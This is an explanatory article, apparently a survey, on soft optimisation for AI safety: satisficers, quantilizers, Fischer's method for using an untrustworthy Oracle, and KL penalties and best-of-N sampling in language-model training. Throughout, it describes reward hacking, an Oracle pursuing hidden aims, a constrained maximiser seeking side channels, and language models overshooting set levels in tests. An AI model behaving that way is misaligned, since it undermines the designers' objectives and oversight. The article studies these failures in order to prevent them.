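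With two measures, the range from the apple example becomes a region on a plane. The agent starts from three reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle, and it can reach any point in the triangle by mixing them. With d measures, it needs d + 1 policies. Each action has its own triangle. The agent slides a copy of its aspiration set into the triangle of each action it is considering, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It then chooses probabilities for these actions so that the average of the copies lies inside the original set. After acting and seeing the new state, it slides and shrinks the set again.

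The agent can choose one candidate action freely. The others lie in the directions of the triangle's corners, and the agent uses them to correct for that action's effect on the totals. The agent makes the freely chosen action as likely as the aspiration allows.

This procedure can be softer than a threshold even when the designers ask for a threshold. Suppose there is one measure and the aspiration set runs from some minimum up to the highest achievable total. The agent starts out as a satisficer, but its aspiration set may shrink as it goes along. The top of the set can then fall below the highest total still achievable, and from that point maximising is no longer acceptable.

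### Does choosing the safest plan bring maximisation back?

Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, maximises an objective, but a great many can satisfy an aspiration. The designers have to decide how the agent should choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest using general safety criteria that don't depend on the task.

One criterion is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. If an agent has one choice left to make, among eight actions that each have a different and certain result, its disordering potential is 3 bits. With 1,024 such actions, it would be 10 bits. Preferring a low disordering potential should steer the agent away from positions of great power. Another criterion compares the agent's behaviour with a default, perhaps one learned from people who do similar tasks.

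But an agent that always picked the action with the best safety score would be a hard optimiser again, like one that minimises an impact penalty. The SatisfIA team shows how this can go badly with an example agent that has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. If the agent minimises a penalty on aspirations near the edge of what is achievable, it harvests the maximum on each of the first two days, even though the penalty seems to favour moderation. If it minimises a penalty on extreme daily harvests instead, it does nothing for four days and then has to rush. Both criteria are based on only one step ahead, and the team expects longer-term ones to do better, but warns that any combination of criteria may leave something out and so become another misspecified objective.

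Its answer is to treat the criteria as influences on a random choice. The agent picks an action a with a probability proportional to

exp(−β × loss(a)),

where the loss combines the safety criteria and β determines how much they matter. Suppose two actions have losses of 1 and 2. With β = 1, the agent picks the safer one 73 per cent of the time. With β = 10, it does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time, which is close to hard optimisation. If nobody knows a sensible value for β, the team suggests fixing the odds between the most and least likely actions and working backwards from there.

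Some maximising remains inside the algorithm, for example when it makes the free choice as likely as possible. The team allows this because the quantity being maximised describes the agent's own policy and not the state of the world. The distinction is reasonable, since maximising a probability in a calculation doesn't harm anyone. A lower β makes the agent's choices more random, which protects against errors in the safety criteria but also makes the agent choose clearly dangerous actions more often when the criteria are right. If a great many of the available actions are dangerous, a weak preference for safe ones won't be enough to avoid them.

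### Satisfactory answers from an untrustworthy optimiser

So far the agent's designers have controlled how it chooses. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer (2024) considers a system they don't control, a powerful "Oracle" that finds excellent solutions to any problem but may have aims of its own. If asked for a satisfactory design, the Oracle could choose one that also serves those aims. Fischer's method removes most of its power to choose among satisfactory designs.

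The users add an arbitrary condition to the problem. They pick a random function that assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accept only answers that get 0. Each answer therefore has a one in m chance of remaining eligible, whether it is safe or dangerous. If there are S satisfactory answers and D of them are dangerous, then

- the chance that any dangerous answer remains eligible is at most D/m, and
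- the chance that no satisfactory answer remains eligible is less than m/S.

The users want m to be much larger than D but smaller than S. For example, suppose there are a trillion satisfactory answers, a thousand of them are dangerous, and m is ten million. The chance that any dangerous answer remains is at most one in 10,000, and the chance that no satisfactory answer remains is less than one in 100,000. About 100,000 satisfactory answers should remain, and the users can check that the Oracle's answer is one of them. If m is so large that only about one satisfactory answer remains, the method amounts to picking a satisfactory answer at random. Fischer notes that this approximates a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every answer equal probability.

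The calculation is sound, but it relies on dangerous answers being rare. Fischer expects them to be rare because an answer must be highly optimised to serve a hidden purpose, and highly optimised answers are rare by definition. The threshold must also be low enough that most satisfactory answers are safe. In Gans's example, one of the two acceptable outputs is bad, so no value of m could work. Fischer describes a version that weights answers by a base distribution, which would fit that case better, since C makes up only 4 per cent of the acceptable outputs by weight.

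The writer Gwern objected in the comments that harmful omissions are common. He imagined asking the Oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Nothing in the plan is malicious, but it uses a database with a default password, and within a day strangers have copied the Oracle and are using it without restrictions. There are many more ways for a computer system to be insecure than secure, so random selection would tend to produce an insecure one. Fischer replied that this was an ordinary security problem that people could prevent by keeping the Oracle off the internet, and that removing a superintelligent adversary was still a great gain. He agreed that the method suits only goals that most satisfactory plans achieve without dangerous steps, and thought that all soft optimisation shares this limit. Another commenter doubted that any world-changing task would qualify.

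Both sides seem right about different tasks. The method looks promising for a mathematical proof, where a program can check the answer and a wrong one does little harm. For a plan to cure cancer, nobody can count the dangerous answers, and Fischer admits it is unclear how to choose m in practice. Lowering m whenever the Oracle fails to answer would be risky, because the Oracle might withhold answers until the condition was loose enough to allow a dangerous one. He calls the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an Oracle.

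For a trustworthy optimiser with a flawed objective, Fischer's simpler suggestion is to give all satisfactory outputs the same score and add some random noise to break the ties. With Gans's three outputs, this would be the fair coin toss between A and C, which averages 0.65.

### Language models told to hold a level

All these designs assume that the agent will keep to its target once it has one. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models do this when simply told to. Several of its tasks involve homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a set level, as the body does with its temperature. At each step the model saw the current levels, its past actions and its rewards, and replied with how much to add. Adding a unit earned one point. Once a quantity was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of that distance. The researchers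 ran each task ten times on each of two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run.

Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage, but with two independent quantities, both sometimes drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their target of 100 for about forty steps, then began to add too much of the second. By the last step that quantity stood at 327, and the model was still adding three units, for a reward of 3 points against a penalty of about 2,270. In another run it added more and more, up to 325 units in one step, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. The quantities also drifted at random, and the model could have let an excess shrink by adding nothing, as both models did when they had only one quantity to manage.

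Another task had no upper limit, but each additional unit was worth less than the last, so the best approach was to divide the ten units at each step fairly evenly between two goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the same goal at every step from the eleventh onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved performance but didn't prevent such failures.

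This is different from Goodhart's law, because the rewards were accurate and the models lost points by overshooting. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or falling back on a tendency to maximise, but they don't claim to know the mechanism. They identified the failures by reading the logs and give no overall failure rates. Both models were small, dated from 2024, and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the results are weak evidence about how often current systems would overshoot. The results are better evidence that a short test can miss the problem, since the failures often came after dozens of correct steps.

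They also support one of the SatisfIA project's working assumptions, that engineers should write the decision rule into the system by hand rather than leave it to emerge from training. The shopping robot's algorithm recalculates its aspiration at every step, which keeps it from slipping into repeating a pattern of behaviour. A language model that has only been told to stay near 100 has no such mechanism. The drawback is that this assumption rules out using a single large network to make the decisions, and the most capable systems today are trained networks.

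### When the level is out of reach

A threshold can also be too high for any option to meet. Shinriki and colleagues examine this in a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options that pay out with unknown probabilities, like a row of slot machines. Their satisficing rule gives each option the value

share of past trials × (average reward − aspiration level),

and always picks the option with the highest value. If some option's average exceeds the level, the rule favours well-tried options that do so, and the agent settles down. If every option falls short, all the values are negative, and an option looks better the less often the agent has tried it. The agent keeps exploring.

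Suppose one option succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. With a level of 0.7, the agent soon settles on the better option. With a level of 1, the two options fall short by 0.1 and 0.5 on average. The agent switches between them until the two values are equal, which happens when it tries the better option five times as often as the other. It therefore keeps spending a sixth of its trials on the worse option indefinitely.

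Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations with eight options. With the level fixed at 1, the total loss compared with always choosing the best option kept growing steadily. When the agent lowered its level in response to what it had observed, the loss was much smaller.

An agent with a smaller loss behaves more like a maximiser, so the loss does not measure safety. If the level lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best options, only the best one is acceptable, and satisficing becomes the same as maximising. Safety therefore depends on how the level is adjusted. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, call an adjustment rule "realistic" if it almost always sets the new level to an average of the old level and the best average performance so far. They call it "ambitious" if it sets the level above that best performance by some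 fixed amount infinitely often. An agent with an ambitious rule never stays satisfied permanently. The rule that Shinriki and colleagues use can lower the level but never raise it above where it started, which is the safer direction.

An impossible aspiration would be wasteful for the shopping robot, and it could also lead the robot to act exactly as a maximiser would. If the household asked for eight apples, more than any plan could deliver, the guarantee would no longer apply. The nearest achievable total is six, and a robot that aimed for six would have to walk to the market and buy both packs.

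## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the better part of ordinary behaviour

How mild a satisficer is depends on its rule for choosing among acceptable options. In Gans's example, a rule that chose between outputs A and C in proportion to their base probabilities did much better than a coin toss, because it kept the rare bad output rare. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, turned this idea into a general method called the quantilizer. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

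### The algorithm

The designers supply a proxy objective, a base distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then takes four steps.

1. It ranks every option by its expected proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, it collects options and adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. If the last option would take the total past q, it counts only the part of that option's probability that it needs.
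4. It picks one of the collected options at random. Each has a probability equal to its counted base probability divided by q.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes more like a maximiser, but it can still choose only options that have some probability in ordinary behaviour.

Few real systems have a complete list of options with their probabilities. But a system that can sample from the base distribution can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing 1,000 samples, scoring them all, and picking one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. A simpler related method, best-of-N, draws N samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-10 is not quite the same as q = 0.1, because about 35 per cent of the time none of the ten samples is from the top tenth of the distribution.

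In Gans's example the proxy ranks C first, then A, then B. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 collects all of C's probability of 0.02 and 0.48 of A's 0.49. It therefore gives C with probability 0.04 and A with probability 0.96, for an average true acceptability of

0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.88.

| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
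| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Lowering q from 1 to about 0.5 removes B. B's probability goes to A and C in proportion to how common they are, and the result improves because A is more than twenty times as common as C. Lowering q further moves probability from A to C. C's share is then 0.02/q, and true acceptability is 0.9 − 0.01/q, which falls slowly at first and then very fast as q decreases. Below a q of about 0.064, the quantilizer does worse than the untuned model.

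The proxy score, meanwhile, improves all the way down the table, so an engineer who watched only the score would keep lowering q. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilizing risky because lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

### A ceiling on harms that nobody has listed

Suppose the designers have overlooked some kind of harm. Let c(a) be the harm that option a does, which is zero or more, let p(a) be the option's base probability, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The last step of the algorithm gives each collected option at most p(a)/q, and every other option gets nothing. So for every option,

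Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, because c(a) is never negative. Adding up over all the options gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The designers don't have to write down what the harm is or know which options cause it. Demski and Garrabrant find this appealing because it lets designers trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. If one apple in a barrel of 1,000 is poisoned and nobody knows which, someone who picks at random from the hundred shiniest has at most a 1 per cent chance of eating it. The risk could be much higher for someone who always takes the shiniest apple, since the poison might be what makes it shine.

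Harm reaches the ceiling only if all of it comes from the options the quantilizer chooses among. This is true of output C, whose probability rises tenfold at q = 0.1, from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. If harm is unrelated to the proxy score, a quantilizer causes no more of it on average than ordinary behaviour does.

The ceiling also depends on how risky ordinary behaviour is. If ordinary behaviour has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, q = 0.01 keeps the chance to at most one in 10,000. If the ordinary chance is one in a hundred, the same q guarantees nothing. The ceiling applies to a single choice, so an agent that quantilizes each of many steps separately may far exceed it overall.

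### Why no other rule does better

Many other rules, including plain imitation, also keep expected harm to at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour for every possible harm function. Taylor proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy score of all such rules.

In the proof, an adversary knows how likely the agent is to choose each option and then decides how much harm each one does, provided that ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 1. Suppose the agent chooses some option a with a probability greater than p(a)/q. The adversary can make that option do harm of 1/p(a) and make everything else harmless. Ordinary behaviour then has an expected harm of p(a) × 1/p(a) = 1, as required, but the agent's expected harm is more than 1/q. So any rule that guarantees an expected harm of at most 1/q must choose each option a with a probability of at most p(a)/q. A quantilizer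 gets the highest proxy score possible within those limits by giving the top-scoring option its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

Best-of-10 can be used to check the theorem. It can choose an option a only if a is among its ten draws, which has a probability of at most 10 × p(a), so the same ceiling applies as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. On average, its choice is at about the 91st percentile of ordinary behaviour by proxy score, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer.

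A guarantee needs some assumption about how the proxy can go wrong, although the adversary may seem too pessimistic, since real harms do not come from an opponent who has read the agent's code. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that if the observed reward might differ from the true reward in any way, no agent's worst-case loss is less than half that of the worst possible agent. They imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If the robot knows nothing about which readings to trust, it has as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes.

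Taylor's modest answer to this difficulty is to assume that ordinary behaviour does little harm on average. Designers who know more about the errors can sometimes do better than a quantilizer. For example, a designer who knew that the fault in Gans's proxy lay in the top 2 per cent could discard that part, choose from the rest of the top half, and get A every time. But if the fault were somewhere else, the same rule would discard the best answers.

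### When what was left out can help as well as harm

Counting only harms assumes that whatever the designers forgot to write down can only make things worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxed this assumption. His "robust reward problem" splits true performance into two parts:

true performance = explicit reward + implicit reward.

The explicit reward is the proxy objective the agent receives. The implicit reward covers everything else the designers care about. The agent's only evidence of the implicit reward is a set of human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. Carey calls the demonstrations k-adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k. For example, a driving instructor may leave "signal before turning" out of the instructions, but must rarely forget to signal when demonstrating.

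He then asked which strategy guarantees the best true performance, whatever the implicit reward turns out to be. The answer depends on how high or low that reward can go.

In Taylor's original setting, the implicit reward is never above zero. A quantilizer then guarantees its average explicit reward minus k/q. Suppose the demonstrations have explicit rewards spread evenly between 0 and 20, and k is 0.5. Imitation averages 10 and guarantees 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses from the top fifth, which averages 18, and guarantees 18 − 2.5 = 15.5.

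The guarantee weakens if the implicit reward can be positive, up to a limit c. Demonstrations with a good average might then combine large hidden losses with offsetting hidden gains, and the quantilizer might keep the losses and discard the gains. Carey's formula therefore subtracts a further c(1 − q)/q. With c = 3, this lowers the guarantee for q = 0.2 by another 12 points to only 3.5, far below imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.6 still guarantees about 11.2, so quantilizing remains the best strategy, but only if it stays much closer to the demonstrations.

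Quantilizing loses its advantage if hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not. The adversary can assign the largest possible loss to every option the quantilizer keeps, and enough hidden gain to the discarded options to make the demonstrations look adequate. The quantilizer then suffers as large a hidden loss as a maximiser could, without getting the maximiser's explicit reward. Depending on the numbers, either maximising or imitating gives a guarantee at least as good as anything in between.

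If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitating the demonstrators carries any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some option more often than they did and another less often. The adversary can put an enormous loss on the first option and a gain on the second that makes the demonstrators break even. The agent's loss can then be arbitrarily large.

The guarantee depends on spreading the choice over many options, so Carey's result also counts against the shortcut of adding a bonus for resembling the demonstrations to the explicit reward and taking the single option with the highest total. If the options vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any exact option has zero probability under the demonstrations, so its hidden loss could be anything without affecting their average hidden loss.

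How well a quantilizer suits a task therefore depends on what the proxy omits, and the guarantee is best suited to contained tasks. When a robot parks a car, most of what the designers forgot is probably harm, such as scraping a wall, so the first case describes it fairly well. In teaching, however, the lessons that give a pupil a lasting interest in a subject may not be the ones that raise test scores most, and a quantilizer that ranks lessons by test scores could discard them along with the bad ones. An agent with wide influence over an economy could have huge effects, both good and bad, that the proxy doesn't record, and then only imitation is safe by this standard. MIRI acknowledged from the start the related problem that ordinary quantilizers behave badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

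### Experiments with quantilizers

Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizing agent in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where the observed reward on some squares was higher than the true reward. The agent collected about as much observed reward as one using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, but much more true reward.

In their analysis, quantilizing works best when squares with a high true reward greatly outnumber the faulty ones. Suppose one faulty square shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0, while ten others show their true worth of 0.9. A maximiser chooses the faulty square and gets nothing. An agent that picks at random among the eleven gets about 0.82 on average. With only one good square instead of ten, it would average 0.45.

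In 2019, Carey moved on to human demonstrations and more complicated games. He altered three standard test environments so that the explicit reward was a poor guide to true performance.

| Game | Human games recorded | Explicit reward | True performance | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
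| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers |

Carey built each quantilizer by training a neural network to copy only the human games with the highest explicit reward. He compared quantilizers with several values of q, the lowest 0.01, to an imitator that copied all the games and a maximiser trained on the explicit reward.

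The quantilizers beat the maximiser on true performance in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Imitation is the more informative comparison, because a maximiser that falls over is easy to beat and an imitator needs no proxy objective.

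In theory, quantilizers should have done better in Video Pinball, where the implicit reward is never above zero and they therefore have a guarantee, than in Hopper, where they have none. Hopper probably went well because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the games that scored highest on the proxy really were better. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not clearly raise even the game score. The amount of data may also have mattered, since the top 1 per cent amounts to about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network has little chance of learning pinball from four games. Carey notes that the quantilizers were trained on only a sample of the base distribution and copied it imperfectly, and the theorems do not account for either problem.

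Most later tests concern variants of best-of-N. *Soft* best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). With β = 0 it ignores the scores, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson makes the number of draws random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses both and proposes an algorithm for stopping at a "hacking threshold", the strength of selection beyond which a higher proxy score comes with a lower true reward. In the three-output example, this threshold is q = 0.51.

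*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compared softer selection with "pessimism", which lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. In experiments that drew up to 512 answers from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pessimism resisted reward hacking better than soft best-of-N, best-of-Poisson or a third softer method, which regularises the sampling. Combining pessimism with those methods gave about the same stability as pessimism alone. It worked best with a fairly heavy weight on unfamiliarity, around 0.6 to 0.8, and did worse if it ignored the original scores altogether. So when a system can recognise suspicious options, penalising them may be more useful than choosing more randomly among all the high-scoring options, but a quantilizer has the advantage when the bad options look normal.

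The underlying problem also occurs beyond text, in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the more candidate actions the system compared, the more it favoured those whose predicted scores were too high. Soft best-of-N is among the remedies it tries.

It remains unsettled whether a quantilizer would restrain a very capable agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says quantilizers are motivated by the intuition that an agent needs more optimisation to find a way to cheat than to find the intended behaviour. It presents limited optimisation as a complement to better oversight, meant to prevent cheating even when nobody can detect it during training. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one of the researchers behind *Risk-Averse AIs* describes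 how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. Sampling and filtering avoids special training for a model that writes short answers, but it is much less practical for an agent that would have to generate and evaluate thousands of complete plans, each lasting months.

### Where the base distribution comes from

Every guarantee so far compares the quantilizer with ordinary behaviour, so a sceptic can object that its safety comes entirely from the base distribution. If that distribution is unsafe, so is the quantilizer. MIRI conceded that the method "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution".

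The simplest base distribution is uniform, which gives every possible action the same probability. For a robot that has to make coffee, nearly all random sequences of motor commands would only make it twitch. If one sequence in a billion produces coffee, q has to be about a billionth, and the ceiling on harm becomes a billion times the harm of random twitching, which is too high to offer much protection. Many of the sequences that achieve anything at all may also do damage.

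Human behaviour is a better source of actions. Suppose people steer the same robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 chooses at random from the best quarter of their attempts. If the proxy ranks attempts that produce coffee above those that don't, the quantilizer succeeds every time, and its expected harm is at most four times that of people's ordinary attempts. People also rarely take many of the strange shortcuts an AI might find. In MIRI's example, an AI could reduce cancer rates by increasing deaths from another disease. People trying to cure cancer hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer that samples from their actions would be unlikely to do it either. However, achieving something people almost never achieve requires a very small q, which raises the limit on expected harm.

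To use human behaviour, a quantilizer needs a model of it. An extremely accurate model might predict a person's next action almost with certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose between. With a less accurate model, the spread of options would partly reflect the model's mistakes rather than the variety of human behaviour. A possible solution is to vary circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as the order of choices on a list or what the person had just been thinking about, and predict the action in each case. Designers would have to choose these variations carefully, because changing the room's temperature, for example, is harmless for most decisions but not for deciding whether to wear a coat.

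A language model is the most convenient base distribution today, because it can produce thousands of samples on request. Designers could ask it for the plan that a capable and well-meaning person would write. But the model has learned from all kinds of text, and it might produce the plan of someone who only believes they are well-meaning. With a very small q, the quantilizer might even select a plan written in the style of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist. The model has had the least data to learn from for rare outputs like these. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines the limits of keeping an AI close to a learned model of a trusted policy.

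The best reply to the sceptic is that a quantilizer makes the designers' job easier but doesn't remove it. They need only a base distribution with a low average level of harm, and they can estimate that level by watching what people do. This is less demanding than finding a proxy that is safe to maximise, which must have no serious error anywhere, even in situations nobody has imagined.

They can't estimate the rate of disasters precisely, though. If they observe 10,000 human attempts without a disaster, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the ceiling on the probability of disaster is then about 3 per cent. Justifying a small q takes a great many observations, or some independent reason to believe that ordinary behaviour is safe.

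### Is a quantilizer just a maximiser with a short output?

Another objection is that quantilizing is little different from an old idea, restricting how much an AI can output. According to this argument, a quantilizer achieves about the same proxy score as a perfect maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, which is ten bits for q = 1/1,024. Many safety researchers doubt that restricting a powerful AI's output is enough to control it. If the two agents are equivalent, those doubts apply to quantilizers as well.

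In this argument, the base distribution consists of random programs, so a strategy that takes n bits to write down turns up about once in 2ⁿ tries. The argument needs a proof that neither agent can do much better than the other.

- The best n-bit strategy makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the base distribution on its own. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ collects options from the top until it has that much probability, so everything it collects scores at least as high as this strategy.
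- Now suppose the maximiser has a long numbered list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. The first few times 2ⁿ entries almost certainly include one in the top 2⁻ⁿ. The maximiser can identify it by its number, which takes about n bits.

The match is inexact by a fixed number of bits, but the mathematics is sound. The pessimistic conclusion also seems right for random programs. If a useful plan takes 1,000 bits to write down, a q small enough to select it reliably would also let through a dangerous plan of the same length that scored higher on the proxy.

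The conclusion is much weaker when the base distribution is human behaviour. A quantilizer that takes the best quarter of people's attempts to make coffee resembles an AI that can send only two bits, to pick one of four random human attempts. Whichever bits the AI sends, the robot will do something that a person did with a joystick. Ten bits would pick from 1,024 attempts, all still human. The equivalence is therefore another way of saying that the base distribution matters, and it adds no separate reason to reject quantilizers.

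Methods with equal proxy scores can also differ in risk. If the list of 1,024 options is drawn afresh each time, the maximiser is doing best-of-1,024, and no option is more than 1,024 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, which is the same limit as the quantilizer's. If the list is fixed, the maximiser picks the same entry whenever it faces the same problem. A harmful top entry would then do harm every time, whereas a quantilizer would spread its choices over the whole top fraction.

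The two agents may also differ internally. A powerful maximiser with a narrow output channel has a reason to look for other ways to affect the world, such as exploiting the physical properties of its memory chips to alter data it should not be able to reach. A quantilizer that works by sampling and scoring need not contain such a search. This advantage disappears if scoring the samples requires a powerful planner to predict their consequences, because the planner might itself contain such a search.

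## Penalties for straying from ordinary behaviour, as used in training language models

Quantilizers have mostly been studied in theory and small experiments, but a related form of soft optimisation was used to train ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. They collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Then they train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for answering too differently from the starting model. The reward model's score is the proxy objective, and the starting model provides the base distribution.

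In October 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models were trained with a penalty for straying from ordinary behaviour. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, counts this training as soft optimisation, but only as a baseline to improve on.

### The penalty and its solution

The training tries to maximise

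average proxy reward − β × KL(new system ‖ base distribution),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and average these logarithms over the outputs the new system produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In Gans's example, a system that always gives output A, which the untuned model gives 49 per cent of the time, is ln(1/0.49) ≈ 0.7 nats from the base distribution. One that always gives output C is ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9 nats away.

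Write p(x) for the base probability of output x and r(x) for its proxy reward. The best distribution is then

P\*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take any other distribution P and use this formula to rewrite the objective:

average reward − β × KL(P ‖ p) = β ln Z − β × KL(P ‖ P\*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every P, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is P\*, which makes the last term zero.

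Gans describes this as an exponential tilting of the base distribution. Whenever one output scores β more than another, the tilting multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.7. Applied to the three outputs, it gives these results:

| β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
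| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |

As β falls, B disappears first because it scores much lower than A. C replaces A more slowly because their scores differ by only 0.02. True acceptability peaks near β = 0.035 at about 0.86, slightly below the quantilizer's best result of 0.88.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives a condition for when true reward peaks under a closely related method, and the same condition applies here. True reward stops improving when it no longer correlates with the proxy among the outputs the system is now producing. In the example, the correlation is about 0.88 under the base distribution and falls to zero at the peak.

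### An average instead of a cap

A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour. The KL penalty sets no such limit, because the factor exp(r/β) keeps growing with the score r.

Suppose a bug in the reward model raises C's score from 0.64 to 1.64. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 still produces C 4 per cent of the time, because it uses only the ranking and C was already at the top. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, C's share rises from 4 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and true acceptability falls from 0.82 to 0.40.

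The same weakness appears if designers fix the KL divergence itself. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution, and it cannot make a one-in-a-million disaster more likely than one in 10,000. Another system at the same distance could cause that disaster 38 per cent of the time. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so a system can use nearly all of its permitted divergence to make one very unlikely outcome much more likely.

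The penalty still gives some protection. Anything with zero probability in the base distribution stays impossible, since giving it any probability would incur an infinite penalty. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a limit on total variation distance, the total amount of probability that a system moves. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions that are best according to the proxy become more likely, even if the base distribution is completely trustworthy. A limit of 0.1 would let a system move ten percentage points of probability to the most extreme option.

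### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N has a similar effect to the KL penalty, and developers can use it without retraining the model. It moves a limited distance from the base distribution, at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

nats. This comes to 1.4 nats for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Researchers used to treat the formula as exact, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points to later proofs that it is only an upper bound. With Gans's three outputs, best-of-10 moves only about 0.8 nats, because most of its ten draws are duplicates.

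As the number of draws grows, soft best-of-N approaches the distribution given by the KL penalty, if it weights each answer by exp(score/β). For scores between 0 and 1, the remaining gap is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N nats, where sinh, the hyperbolic sine, grows exponentially. For β = 0.5, 14 draws guarantee a gap below 0.1 nats, but for β = 0.1 that guarantee takes about 55,000. Imitating a weak penalty, which permits strong selection, may therefore take far more draws than imitating a strong one. Best-of-Poisson, which uses a random number of draws, comes within 0.007 nats of the penalised solution with the same average score, at least when the scores are spread evenly.

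*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also proves that under best-of-N or best-of-Poisson, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so if it has risen and then started to fall, drawing more answers will not raise it again.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall by splitting the possible loss from best-of-N into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows like ε√N, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, because more draws are also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second part is about 0.1 for 100 draws and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000. These figures ignore constant factors, and many reward models will do better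 than this worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

### Measuring overoptimisation

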